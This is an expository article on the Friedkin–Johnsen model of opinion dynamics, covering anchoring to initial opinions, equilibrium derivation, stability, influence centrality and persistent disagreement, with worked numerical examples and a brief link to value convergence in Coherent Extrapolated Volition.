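# Anchoring to initial opinions and persistent disagreement in the Friedkin–Johnsen model

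## Why averaging alone predicts agreement

The Friedkin–Johnsen model is a mathematical model of how people's opinions change as they influence one another. Each person repeatedly averages the group's opinions, but always gives a fixed share of the weight to their own initial opinion. The group's opinions settle, usually without agreement. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen developed the model at the University of California, Santa Barbara, from 1990 on. It is still commonly used in the field of opinion dynamics. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, count it among the five main models in which an opinion can take any value on a continuous scale.

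Friedkin and Johnsen amended an older, simpler model in which people only average one another's opinions. Surprisingly, almost any group that follows the older model ends in complete agreement.

### Opinions as numbers, influence as weights

An opinion in these models is a number, such as the probability a person gives to an event, a position on a scale from strongly against to strongly for, or the percentage of a budget a person would spend on a cause. An opinion with several parts is a list of numbers, and each number follows the same rule separately. The numbers leave out a lot, including people's reasons, so two people whose opinions are both 60 count as agreeing even if their reasons have nothing in common.

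The influence matrix, W, is a table with one row and one column for each person. The entry w_ij is the weight that person i gives to person j's current opinion. No weight is negative, and every row sums to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe the weights as a finite resource that each person distributes between himself or herself and the others. Two people can give each other different weights. For example, a student may give a teacher's opinion a weight of 0.5, while the teacher gives the student's opinion a weight near 0.

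The rule for updating, which the literature calls the French–DeGroot model, is then one line:

x(k+1) = Wx(k)

Here x(k) is the list of everyone's opinions after k rounds. In each round, each person multiplies every current opinion, including their own, by the weight they give it, and adds up the results to get their new opinion. Everyone updates at the same time.

Suppose Ana and Ben run a charity and disagree about what percentage of its money to spend abroad. Ana starts at 20% and Ben at 80%. In each round, Ana gives her own current opinion a weight of 0.7 and Ben's 0.3. Ben is harder to move, so he gives his own a weight of 0.8 and Ana's 0.2.

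| Round | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 38 | 68 | 30 |
| 2 | 47 | 62 | 15 |
| 3 | 51.5 | 59 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 53.75 | 57.5 | 3.75 |

The gap halves each round, and both opinions approach 56. In general, if Ana gives Ben's opinion weight a and Ben gives Ana's weight b, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − a − b. The gap shrinks toward zero if this factor is strictly between −1 and 1, so the two approach agreement for every choice of weights except two. If a and b are both 0, neither listens and the gap never changes. If both are 1, they swap opinions every round and never agree.

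They meet at (b × Ana's start + a × Ben's start) / (a + b). This is closer to Ben's start because he moves less than Ana. If they had swapped weights, they would have met at 44. The consensus therefore depends on where people began and how much weight each gave the other's opinion. Nothing in the averaging steers it toward a correct answer, if there is one.

Ana and Ben still approach agreement even if each gives 99% of the weight to his or her own opinion and only 1% to the other's. The gap shrinks by 2% a round, so after about 230 rounds only a hundredth of it remains. The weight that each person gives to himself or herself goes to the current opinion, which already includes some of the other's opinion from earlier rounds. Once Ana has moved from 20 to 38, her own weight goes to 38. The rule keeps no record of 20, so nothing in it brings her back there.

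### When a whole group agrees

The two exceptions for Ana and Ben are small versions of the only two things that can prevent consensus in a group of any size. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, a group reaches consensus from any set of starting opinions exactly when it meets two requirements. At least one person's opinion must reach everybody else, directly or through a chain of listeners, and the people with that reach must not be caught in an endless cycle, like two people who keep swapping views. If everyone gives at least some weight to their own current opinion, such cycling cannot happen, so only the first requirement remains.

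An average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. The gap between them therefore never widens, and the condition guarantees that it shrinks to zero.

Whether the group agrees depends only on which weights are above zero. The sizes of those weights affect how fast the group converges and the opinion it settles on. If two camps ignore each other completely, and everyone in each camp listens to everyone else in it, each camp reaches its own consensus and the two stay apart. But if one member of the first camp gives a weight of 0.001 to one member of the second, and no one in the second camp gives weight to anyone in the first, the whole first camp eventually moves to the second camp's consensus.

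The social psychologist John French published the first version of the model in 1956 as a theory of social power rather than agreement. By social power he meant a person's ability to move the group's eventual opinion. In French's version, people give equal weight to every opinion they hear, including their own. Proskurnikov and Tempo work through a case with three people in a line. Each end person hears only themselves and the middle person, who hears all three. The final consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with a weight of 2/7 for each end person and 3/7 for the middle person, so the middle person has 1.5 times as much influence as either of the others. French stated conditions for consensus without proofs, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them.

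The statistician Morris DeGroot arrived at the same rule in 1974 with a different purpose. He wanted a panel of experts, each with their own probabilities for the outcomes of an experiment, to agree on one shared set. DeGroot allowed any weights, and a practical advantage of his procedure is that no expert needs to know the opinions of the whole panel. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) notes that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published an identical model two years later. Guaranteed consensus was DeGroot's goal, and it is a problem only when the rule is read as a description of how groups actually behave.

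### Abelson's puzzle

Experiments on pairs of people had found that two discussants move toward each other. In 1964, Robert Abelson extended this finding to larger groups with a continuous-time equation in which each opinion drifts toward each of the others at a rate proportional to the distance between them. This is the French–DeGroot model with the rounds made infinitely short. People can no longer keep swapping opinions, and the group reaches consensus if and only if at least one person's opinion can reach everyone else, directly or through others.

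Abelson then tried to avoid this result by letting the strength of the pull depend on the two opinions involved. For instance, people with very different opinions might move each other only a little. He concluded that the group would still agree as long as the pull never vanished. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, this claim is false as stated, but it holds if the pull varies continuously with the opinions.

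Meanwhile, sociologists who studied real controversies in towns kept finding that opinions clustered around two positions, with few people in between. Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" of such studies. This question is now called the community cleavage problem, or Abelson's diversity puzzle. In 1997 Robert Axelrod asked why differences persist at all if interaction makes people more alike, and *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) opens with his version of the problem.

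The averaging model allows some lasting disagreement, but this does little to explain why people who listen to one another still disagree. Sealed-off camps stay divided, as above, but their members never listen to the other camps. A group can also contain two members with different opinions who never move, because each gives a weight of 1 to his or her own opinion. If a third person gives equal weight to these two opinions and his or her own, the third person's opinion ends up exactly halfway between theirs. These three people are in contact and permanently hold three different views, but two of them are immune to influence, whereas the experiments on pairs had found people who shift toward each other.

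### Keeping the starting view in every round

A model can avoid predicting agreement if people influence each other while something fixed also influences them. Taylor built the first such model, in continuous time, by extending Abelson's equation. He added communication sources, such as mass media, whose positions stay fixed and which keep influencing people as they influence each other. Opinions then typically settle into lasting division, and the sources' positions determine where they settle. Each person can also have a private source, which resembles a standing conviction more than a newspaper.

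Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, built the version of the model that works in rounds. In their account, a person's circumstances and characteristics determine his or her opinion before anyone talks. Earlier models let these causes affect opinions only at the start. But a farmer who opposes a water tax because her farm uses a lot of water still owns that farm after the town meeting. The 1990 model therefore lets the original causes act again in every later round, so each update combines the opinions of others with the person's starting opinion. That starting opinion is the person's anchor, and its share of the weight is his or her stubbornness.

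In the 1990 version, this share was the same for everyone. Friedkin and Johnsen restated the theory in 1999, and *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017) describes the restatement as DeGroot's pooling combined with people's ongoing attachment to their initial opinions. In the now-standard form, each person has their own level of stubbornness. The models of French, Harary and DeGroot are the limiting case in which stubbornness goes to zero.

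In their 1990 paper, Friedkin and Johnsen mention Abelson's work only in a footnote, among theories that their model does not cover. They were addressing a dispute in sociology between researchers who studied how groups enforce conformity and researchers who studied lasting conflict. They argued that one process of influence produces both. When starting opinions are close together and influence is strong, a dissenter moves toward the group, and the result looks like conformity. The same calculation leaves opinions scattered when they start far apart and influence is weak or very uneven. Friedkin later took up the cleavage problem by name in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology* (2015).

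The model shows that attachment to an initial opinion is enough to produce persistent disagreement, meaning a settled state in which people still hold different opinions. It does not show that real disagreement arises this way. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) describes stubbornness as only one of the factors that can split a group. The best-known alternatives are bounded confidence models, in which, as Noorazar explains, people ignore any opinion too far from their own. These models drop Abelson's assumption that the pull between opinions never quite vanishes, so clusters can form even if no one is attached to an initial opinion. Either mechanism could explain a town's divided opinions at a single moment.

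### Why the question reaches ethics

The same mathematics could describe opinions about what matters in life, as well as opinions about taxes or probabilities. Whether people would come to agree about what matters, given enough time and thought, is an old question in moral philosophy. Proposals for what a very powerful AI should aim at have made it a practical question too. The best known is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In its first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky calls that informed choice Fred's volition, and extends the idea from missing facts to values. The AI would work out what humankind would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and look for wishes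 on which this extrapolation converges.

Yudkowsky also asks what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", and he rejects extrapolating each person as if they decided everything alone in a padded cell. The values people would reach through this imagined reflection therefore depend partly on how they influence one another along the way. He doesn't claim that they do this by averaging, and he thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand moral theory for everyone to find. But the two models above suggest how much the result could depend on the way people influence one another. If reflective people resembled Ana and Ben, they would all end up with the same values, though which values would depend on where they started and how they listened to each other. If each of them also kept even a modest attachment to their initial values, some of the original disagreement could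 survive any amount of discussion.

Is a fixed weight on one's starting view a good model of how people hold on to their values when they reflect, or of how they ought to? If it is, what would they end up valuing, and how much of that would just be carried over from their starting values?

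## The update rule and its equilibrium

Friedkin and Johnsen's rule mixes each person's anchor into every round of averaging. Person i's next opinion is

x_i(k+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) + s_i u_i

The sum Σ_j w_ij x_j(k) is the French–DeGroot average of everyone's current opinions, and the susceptibility λ_i is the weight on this average. The remaining weight, s_i = 1 − λ_i, is person i's stubbornness. It goes to the anchor u_i, which is the same in every round. In the standard model, the anchor is the person's initial opinion, u_i = x_i(0). Stubbornness ranges from 0, where the person only averages, to 1, where the person never leaves the anchor.

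Stubbornness differs from w_ii, the weight a person gives their own current opinion. Even a w_ii of 0.99 didn't keep Ana and Ben from approaching agreement about their charity's budget. Suppose they return to their original weights (0.7 and 0.3 for Ana, 0.8 and 0.2 for Ben) and each has a stubbornness of only 0.1. In the first round, Ana moves to 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × 20 = 36.2, instead of 38. The two eventually settle at about 49.5 and 60.4.

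In their 1999 version, Friedkin and Johnsen set s_i equal to w_ii, which left them fewer quantities to estimate from data. Proskurnikov and Tempo let the two differ, and they can also differ in the mathematics below. Proskurnikov and Tempo also point out that the anchored rule is still French–DeGroot averaging in a larger group, where each anchor acts like an extra member whose opinion never changes and whom only one person hears.

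### Deriving the equilibrium

To handle everyone at once, let Λ be the table with the susceptibilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The rule is then

x(k+1) = ΛWx(k) + (I − Λ)u

At the equilibrium x*, another round changes nothing, so x* = ΛWx* + (I − Λ)u. Moving the terms in x* to one side gives (I − ΛW)x* = (I − Λ)u, and therefore

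x* = (I − ΛW)^(-1)(I − Λ)u = Vu

V is the control matrix. Its entry v_ij is the weight of person j's anchor in person i's final opinion.

This shows where the group would stay put, but not that it ever gets there. For that, apply the rule k times:

x(k) = (ΛW)^k x(0) + [I + ΛW + (ΛW)² + … + (ΛW)^(k−1)](I − Λ)u

The first term is what remains of the opinions people started with. The second adds up the contributions of the anchors, including each person's own, those that arrived through one other person, those that arrived through two, and so on. If the first term shrinks to zero, the bracketed sum approaches (I − ΛW)^(-1), just as 1 + r + r² + … approaches 1/(1 − r) for a number r between 0 and 1. Ravazzi, Frasca and colleagues (2013) prove convergence this way in *Ergodic Randomized Algorithms and Dynamics over Networks*.

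### An example with three people

Three people weigh all three current opinions equally, so every w_ij is 1/3. Their anchors are 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and each has a stubbornness of 0.2. Everyone hears the same average, m, so at equilibrium x_i = 0.8m + 0.2u_i. Averaging this equation over the three people gives m = 0.8m + 0.2 × 0.4, because the anchors average 0.4. So m is 0.4 as well, and

x_i = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2u_i

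The final opinions are 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50. The same line also gives the entries of V. Each person's own anchor has weight 0.2 + 0.8/3 = 7/15 in their final opinion, and each of the other two anchors has weight 4/15.

If the three people start at their anchors, they reach equilibrium in one round, because the first average they hear is already 0.4, its equilibrium value. This happens only because everyone has the same weights and the same stubbornness. Convergence is gradual, which is more typical, if all three first announce 0.9, perhaps to please their boss, while their anchors stay at 0, 0.3 and 0.9.

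| Round | Opinions if they open at their anchors | Opinions if all open at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.72, 0.78, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.32, 0.38, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.39, 0.51 |

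In the right-hand column, every opinion is 0.40 above its equilibrium value after the first round and 0.32 above it after the second. The gap keeps shrinking by a fifth each round.

### When the opening opinions die out

The model is stable, meaning that the group settles at the same equilibrium whatever opinions it starts with, if and only if everyone is either stubborn to some degree or gives weight, directly or through a chain of others, to someone who is. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) established this condition in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*.

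We can see why this is enough by tracking how much of each person's opinion still comes from the opening opinions. At the start, the share is 100% for everyone. Suppose Ana has a stubbornness of 0.2, and Ben has none but gives 10% of his weight to Ana. After one round, 20% of Ana's opinion comes from her anchor and 80% from opening opinions, while Ben's still comes entirely from opening opinions. After the second round, 2% of Ben's opinion comes from Ana's anchor, because he gives a tenth of his weight to her, and 98% comes from opening opinions.

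In a group of n people, no chain needs more than n − 1 links, so after n rounds everyone's share is below 100%. If the largest remaining share is r, another n rounds reduce it to at most r², the next n to at most r³, and so on toward zero. The condition is also necessary. Someone who is not stubborn and hears no stubborn person, even indirectly, takes in nothing from any anchor, so their share stays at 100%.

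How fast the shares fall depends on the length of the chains and the strength of their links. Suppose everyone can reach a person with a stubbornness of at least δ through at most m links, each with a weight of at least ε. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* proves that every m + 1 rounds multiply the remaining share by at most 1 − δε^m. With δ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and m = 1, this factor is the 98% from Ben's case. The bound is exact for a ring of ten people who each listen only to the next person, if one has a stubbornness of 0.2 and the rest have none. An opinion passes the stubborn person once every ten rounds and loses a fifth of its weight there, so the opening opinions take about 210 rounds to fall below 1% of everyone's view. If all ten people had a stubbornness of 0.2, it would take 21 rounds.

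People who are neither stubborn nor influenced, directly or through others, by anyone stubborn follow the French–DeGroot rule among themselves. They may agree, split into separate camps or cycle. In a closed group, all members influence one another, directly or through others, and hear nobody else. A closed group with no stubborn member either agrees or can keep cycling, depending on its structure. Tian and Wang (2018), in *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents*, show that the whole population settles from every set of initial opinions exactly when no such group can cycle.

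Once a closed group of this kind has agreed, its opinion acts as one more anchor for anyone who listens to it. But if the group is two people who swap opinions every round, an outside listener's opinion can also keep oscillating, even if the listener has an anchor. Tian and Wang also show that the starting opinion of a person with no stubbornness has no effect on anyone's final opinion if that person hears a stubborn person, even indirectly.

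### What the formula guarantees

From here on, we assume the stability condition holds. Every entry of V is then nonnegative, because the series that produces V only adds and multiplies nonnegative numbers. Each row of V also sums to 1. If everyone's anchor is 1, the equilibrium is for everyone to hold opinion 1, because averaging leaves those opinions unchanged. The equilibrium is also Vu, which lists the row sums of V when all the anchors are 1, so each row sum must be 1.

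Each final opinion is therefore a weighted average of the anchors, so it lies between the lowest and highest anchors. If the three people in the example had all started at 1, above every anchor, they would still have ended at 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50.

Because the entries in each row of V are nonnegative and sum to 1, no predicted final opinion is off by more than the largest error in the anchors. If every anchor is accurate to within 0.05, so is every prediction. Raising one person's anchor also never lowers anyone's final opinion, since V has no negative entries.

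If everyone is at least a little stubborn, there is also a simple guarantee about speed. Let e_i(k) be the distance between person i's opinion after k rounds and his or her equilibrium opinion. Subtracting the equilibrium equation from the update rule cancels the anchors and leaves

e_i(k+1) = λ_i Σ_j w_ij e_j(k)

An average of errors can't be larger in size than the largest of them. So after each round, the group's largest error is at most λ_max times its previous size, where λ_max is the highest susceptibility in the group. If λ_max is 0.8, the largest error falls below 1% of its original size within 21 rounds, but if λ_max is 0.99, this can take 459 rounds.

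The same subtraction shows that opening statements don't affect the equilibrium, as long as the anchors stay fixed. If two discussions have the same people, weights and anchors but different opening statements, the difference between them follows the equation for e_i and shrinks to zero, which is why the two columns of the table converge. A bluff in the first round, for example, has no lasting effect if the bluffer's anchor stays the same. In the standard model, a person's opening opinion is also their anchor, so changing it does change the equilibrium, but only because the anchor changes. For reflection on values, this would mean that the endpoint depends on the views people remain attached to, and not on how the conversation opened.

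### The equilibrium as a random walk

The entries of V are also probabilities. *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2024) describes an imaginary walk that starts at person i and stops there with probability s_i. Otherwise it moves to person j with probability w_ij, where j may be i again. The same rule applies at j, with s_j and j's weights, and so on until the walk stops. The result is the anchor of the person at whom the walk stops, and the average result over many walks is person i's equilibrium opinion. The entry v_ij is the probability that a walk from i stops at j.

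To see why, let h_i be the average anchor returned by walks starting at i. The walk stops immediately with probability s_i and returns u_i. Otherwise, it moves to person j with probability w_ij and continues as if it had started there. So h_i = s_i u_i + λ_i Σ_j w_ij h_j. This is the equilibrium equation, which has only one solution, so h_i is person i's equilibrium opinion.

In the three-person example, a walk from the first person stops there immediately with probability 0.2. Otherwise, it moves to one of the three at random, and from then on it is equally likely to end at any of them. The chance that it ends at the first person is therefore 0.2 + 0.8/3, which is the 7/15 from before. The walk visits five people on average, counting repeat visits, since it has one chance in five of stopping at each. The stability condition means that the walk is certain to stop eventually from every starting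 point.

Proskurnikov and Tempo explain that PageRank, the measure Google used to rank web pages, is based on the same mathematics. An imaginary surfer follows links at random but, with probability 0.15 at each step, opens a random page instead. In the terms used here, every page has a stubbornness of 0.15, and its PageRank is the probability that a walk from a randomly chosen page stops there.

### A person left alone

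A person who hears nobody else has w_ii = 1, and the rule reduces to

x_i(k+1) = λ_i x_i(k) + s_i u_i

A person alone who starts at the anchor stays there. Suppose instead that the first person in the example, whose anchor is 0, leaves the group after it has settled, with an opinion of 0.32. The opinion then falls to 0.256, 0.205 and 0.164 in the first three rounds, and to 0.034 after ten. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the anchor, so the opinion approaches 0. Stubbornness affects only the speed of this return, so even a stubbornness of 0.01 eventually brings the person back to the anchor.

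Under the French–DeGroot rule, the same person would keep an opinion of 0.32 after leaving. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, by contrast, other people's influence lasts only as long as the contact does. If the two people who stay now split their weight equally between themselves, their opinions rise from 0.38 and 0.50 to 0.54 and 0.66, because the departed person's anchor at 0 no longer pulls them down.

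Fixed anchors are a strong assumption about people. Someone persuaded by a good argument usually keeps her new opinion after the discussion ends, and a model with fixed anchors cannot represent that lasting change.

### Taking turns and talking in pairs

The update rule so far assumes that everyone updates at the same moment, which real groups rarely do. Friedkin and Johnsen acknowledged this in 1999. In their experiments, people discussed an issue in pairs over the phone.

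If people instead update one at a time, each using the others' latest opinions, the equilibrium is the same because it is still the only set of opinions that nobody's update would change. When everyone is stubborn, the group also converges to it. Each update leaves that person's error at no more than λ_max times the largest error in the group and doesn't change anyone else's opinion. So once everyone has updated, the largest error is at most λ_max times what it was. The order of updates doesn't matter, as long as everyone keeps updating.

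Without anchors, the order of updating affects the final opinions. With their original weights and no stubbornness, Ana and Ben agree on 56 if they update together. If they alternate and Ana goes first, they agree on about 60.9, because she moves toward Ben before he has moved. If Ben goes first, they agree on about 52.7. If each has a stubbornness of 0.1, all three procedures end at the same pair of opinions, 49.5 and 60.4, so anchors prevent agreement but also make the outcome independent of who updates first.

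If people instead meet at random, their opinions generally never settle. In *Gossips and Prejudices*, Frasca, Ravazzi and colleagues (2013) study a version in which each step pairs a listener with a partner at random. The listener's new opinion combines the listener's current opinion and anchor with the partner's opinion. A person can also be paired with themselves, in which case they move back toward their anchor.

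The three-person example shows why the opinions keep moving. In Frasca and colleagues' version, a listener who meets someone else gives a weight of 2/3 to their own current opinion, 4/15 to the partner's and 1/15 to the anchor. Suppose the group is at its equilibrium of 0.32, 0.38 and 0.50, and the first person is randomly chosen to listen. Meeting the third person moves the first person's opinion to 0.347, meeting the second moves it to 0.315, and updating alone moves it to 0.299. Every possible update therefore moves the opinion away from 0.32, but the average of the three results is exactly 0.32, so the opinion doesn't drift on average.

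This holds in general. The expected change in a random meeting is in the same direction as the change in a simultaneous round, but smaller. As a result, each person's opinion fluctuates forever, while its average over time converges to the equilibrium opinion x_i*. Parsegov and colleagues extend this result to opinions on several connected topics. According to Ravazzi and colleagues, the time averages converge at a rate of 1/k after k meetings, much more slowly than opinions in simultaneous rounds, where the error shrinks exponentially.

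Frasca and colleagues apply both procedures to a group of four from Friedkin and Johnsen's experiments, whose opinions on a scale from 1 to 100 went from 25, 25, 75 and 85 to 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under the simultaneous rule, the opinions settle at those final values. In the random version, the opinions oscillate while their averages over time settle. The example shows only that the two procedures match. It doesn't test the model, because the weights were partly calculated from the group's final opinions.

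The time averages match the simultaneous rule's equilibrium only if the weights used in each meeting are chosen to make them match. People must be less stubborn in a single meeting than in a full round. In the three-person example, the anchor gets a weight of 1/15 in each meeting instead of 1/5. With other weights, the time averages would still settle, but generally at different values. Ravazzi and colleagues see the match as further justification for Friedkin and Johnsen's simultaneous rule. That seems fair if the meeting weights describe how people actually talk, which neither paper tests.

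These results all assume that the weights stay fixed. If a group keeps switching between two sets of weights, using each for a long stretch, its opinions can swing between the two corresponding equilibria forever. *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* also gives a case in which an opening opinion never dies out. In each round, one of two people returns fully to his or her anchor while the other adopts the opinion that person held just before, and the two swap roles every round. The opening opinion of whoever resets first passes to the other person in that round and back in the next. Repeating either round with unchanged weights would satisfy the stability condition and erase that opinion.

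## How much disagreement survives and whose starting view counts

When the three people in the example started at their anchors, their opinions began 0.9 apart and ended 0.18 apart, and the group's average stayed at 0.4. Neither result is typical. How much disagreement survives depends on who listens to whom as well as on stubbornness, and the average can move far toward the anchors of the most stubborn people.

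### The shrinkage factor

The easiest case to solve is a group in which everyone has the same susceptibility λ and W is symmetric, meaning that any two people give each other equal weight. Each anchor is the group's average plus a deviation. For some patterns of deviations, the average that each person hears differs from the group's average by μ times that person's own deviation, with the same μ for everyone. Such a pattern is an eigenvector of W, and μ is its eigenvalue.

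Suppose that at equilibrium every deviation is r times its original size. Each person hears a deviation of μr and gives it a weight of λ. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to the anchor, where the deviation still has its full size. So r = λμr + (1 − λ), which gives

r = (1 − λ) / (1 − λμ)

With a symmetric W, any set of deviations is a sum of patterns like this, and each pattern shrinks by its own factor regardless of the others. The group's average doesn't change.

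μ is the share of a disagreement that would survive one round of averaging without anchors. It is close to 1 when people mostly hear others who deviate in the same direction as they do, 0 when everyone hears the same balanced mix, and negative when people mostly hear their opponents. For two people who listen only to each other, μ is −1, and with λ = 0.8 only a ninth of their disagreement survives.

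In a fully mixed group, where everyone weighs all opinions equally, μ is 0 for every disagreement and the factor is 1 − λ. With λ = 0.8, a fifth of the disagreement survives, as in the three-person example. In a group split into two equally large camps, each person might instead give 99% of the weight to their own camp and 1% to the other, spread evenly within each camp. For the disagreement between the camps, μ is then 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. About 93% of that disagreement survives with λ = 0.8, and about a third with λ = 0.99.

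Disagreements inside a camp still have a μ of 0, so they shrink much more. The table shows the result for two camps of two people each.

| Anchor | Final opinion, λ = 0.8 | Final opinion, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2 | 39.8 |
| 30 | 24.2 | 40.0 |
| 70 | 75.8 | 60.0 |
| 90 | 79.8 | 60.2 |

With λ = 0.8, the opinions cover a narrower range than before, but the gap between the camps has widened from 40 to about 52 because the moderates in each camp moved toward their more extreme partners. Abelson wanted a model to produce this kind of two-peaked outcome, although here the camps already differed in their anchors.

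The factor can also be written as s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − μ)), where s is everyone's stubbornness. Half of a disagreement survives when s equals (1 − s)(1 − μ). This happens at a stubbornness of 0.5 in the fully mixed group, but at slightly less than 0.02 between the two camps. So to predict how much people will still disagree, we need to know both how stubborn they are and how much the opposing sides hear each other.

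Raising everyone's stubbornness equally raises the factor for every disagreement. Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2025) prove in *Do Stubborn Users Always Cause More Polarization and Disagreement?* that doing so never lowers polarization, which they measure as the sum of squared deviations from the average. Their proof also covers networks with mutual ties where some people have more ties than others. In their version, everyone gives the anchor the same weight, k, on the same scale as the weights of their ties, so a person with many ties is less stubborn in the sense used here. The factor becomes k / (k + ℓ), where ℓ is larger the more a disagreement divides people with ties to each other.

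### Stubbornness as influence

When people differ in stubbornness, the average moves. In a fully mixed group, everyone hears the same average m, so x_i = (1 − s_i)m + s_i u_i. Averaging this over the group gives m again on the left. The two terms in m without s_i cancel, which leaves m Σs_i = Σs_i u_i, and therefore

m = Σs_i u_i / Σs_i

Each anchor counts in proportion to its owner's stubbornness. If the anchors are again 0, 0.3 and 0.9, but the stubbornness values are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.48/0.7, or about 0.686, and the final opinions are about 0.62, 0.65 and 0.79. The third person has moved by only about 0.11, while the other two have moved more than half of the way to the third person's initial view.

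Resisting influence gives a person more influence over others, because a stubborn person brings their initial opinion back into the discussion in every round, while an open person passes on a mixture of what others think.

Friedkin's measure of a person's overall influence, called influence centrality, captures this for any network. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, it extends French's idea of social power to groups that don't reach consensus. Person j's influence centrality is the average of the entries in column j of V:

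c_j = (1/n) Σ_i v_ij

Person j's centrality, c_j, is the weight of j's anchor in the group's average final opinion, and the centralities of all members sum to 1. In the fully mixed group, c_j is s_j / Σs_i, so the three people have centralities of 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7.

In the random walk from the previous section, j's influence c_j is the probability that a walk starting at a randomly chosen person stops at j. This equals the average number of times the walk visits j, multiplied by the chance s_j that it stops on each visit. People therefore gain influence when others hear them, directly or through a chain of people, and when they hold on to their anchors.

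In *Fairness in Opinion-Formation Dynamics*, Theologis, Pitoura and colleagues (2026) prove that in a connected network where everyone is partly stubborn, if any member of a group becomes more stubborn, the group's total influence rises and everyone else's total falls. Because this holds for any division of the population into two groups, including those where one group is a single person, becoming more stubborn raises a person's own influence and lowers that of every other person. They also prove that adjusting stubbornness can produce any division of influence between two groups, without changing anyone's anchor or ties. They propose using this to give a minority a fair share of influence, by encouraging its members to stand by their views and others to be more receptive.

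Since influence always sums to 1, people can also compete for it. If the first two people in the example raise their stubbornness to 0.5 to match the third, the average returns to 0.4 and the final opinions are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.65. Compared with when everyone had a stubbornness of 0.2, nobody has more influence, but the range of final opinions has grown from 0.18 to 0.45. The formula does not depend on whether a stubborn person has good reasons, which is an ethical problem if the opinions are values.

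### One stubborn person or two

If one person is wholly stubborn, and everyone else has no stubbornness and hears that person at least indirectly, the whole group ends up agreeing with the stubborn person, because a random walk can stop only at that person.

Even a stubbornness of 0.01 is enough for one person to determine the whole group's final opinion, if everyone else's stubbornness is exactly zero. That person moves toward the others at first, but everyone eventually settles on that person's initial opinion because it is the group's only anchor.

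A second stubborn person with a different anchor prevents consensus. If everyone agreed on some opinion c, a person with stubbornness s > 0 and anchor u would have to satisfy c = (1 − s)c + su, which is possible only if u = c. So exact consensus requires everyone who is at all stubborn to have the same anchor. Even two people with a stubbornness of 0.001 and different anchors prevent it, although the remaining disagreement may be too small to notice.

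### When everyone is almost completely open

A group with very little stubbornness comes close to agreement, but usually on a different opinion from the French–DeGroot consensus.

To see why, assume that everyone influences everyone else, directly or through others. Let π_i be person i's network influence, the weight of i's starting opinion in the French–DeGroot consensus. These weights sum to 1, and a round of averaging leaves the π-weighted average of the group's opinions unchanged.

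At equilibrium, let y_i be the average that person i hears. The update rule gives

x_i = y_i + s_i(u_i − y_i)

Now take the π-weighted average of both sides. The x's and the y's have the same π-weighted average, because the y's are just the x's after a round of averaging. They cancel, which leaves

Σπ_i s_i(u_i − y_i) = 0

This holds exactly, however stubborn people are. It means that the pulls of the anchors have to balance.

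Next, let everyone's stubbornness shrink toward zero while its ratios stay fixed, so that if Ana is twice as stubborn as Ben, she remains so. The difference between x_i and y_i shrinks to zero too, so in the limit everyone holds exactly the average they hear. This is possible only if everyone agrees. The person with the highest opinion can match the average they hear only if all the people they listen to share that opinion, and the same is then true of those people, and so on through the whole group. Replacing every y_i in the balance equation with the common opinion c gives

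c = Σπ_i s_i u_i / Σπ_i s_i

Each anchor therefore counts in proportion to network influence times relative stubbornness. Pironti (2018), in *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model*, proves this with an error bound that shrinks in proportion to the largest stubbornness. The proof also covers groups that would cycle forever without anchors. For those groups, π is the set of weights for which the weighted average of opinions stays the same after a round without anchors.

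Ana and Ben have network influences of 0.4 and 0.6, and their French–DeGroot consensus is 56. If Ana's stubbornness is 0.002 and Ben's is 0.001, their relative weights are 0.4 × 2 and 0.6 × 1. The formula then gives about 45.7, so a difference of 0.001 in stubbornness moves the outcome by about 10 percentage points. The exact solution is 45.6 for Ana and 45.8 for Ben.

If everyone is equally stubborn, the ratios drop out and only network influence counts, as Proskurnikov and Tempo had already shown. At the other extreme, if everyone is wholly stubborn, each person has an influence centrality of 1/n, because no one's anchor affects anyone else. When French's three people in a line share a susceptibility λ, the middle person's centrality is (2 + λ)/(6 + λ), which rises from 1/3 when λ is 0 to French's 3/7 as λ approaches 1. At λ = 0.8 it is about 0.41.

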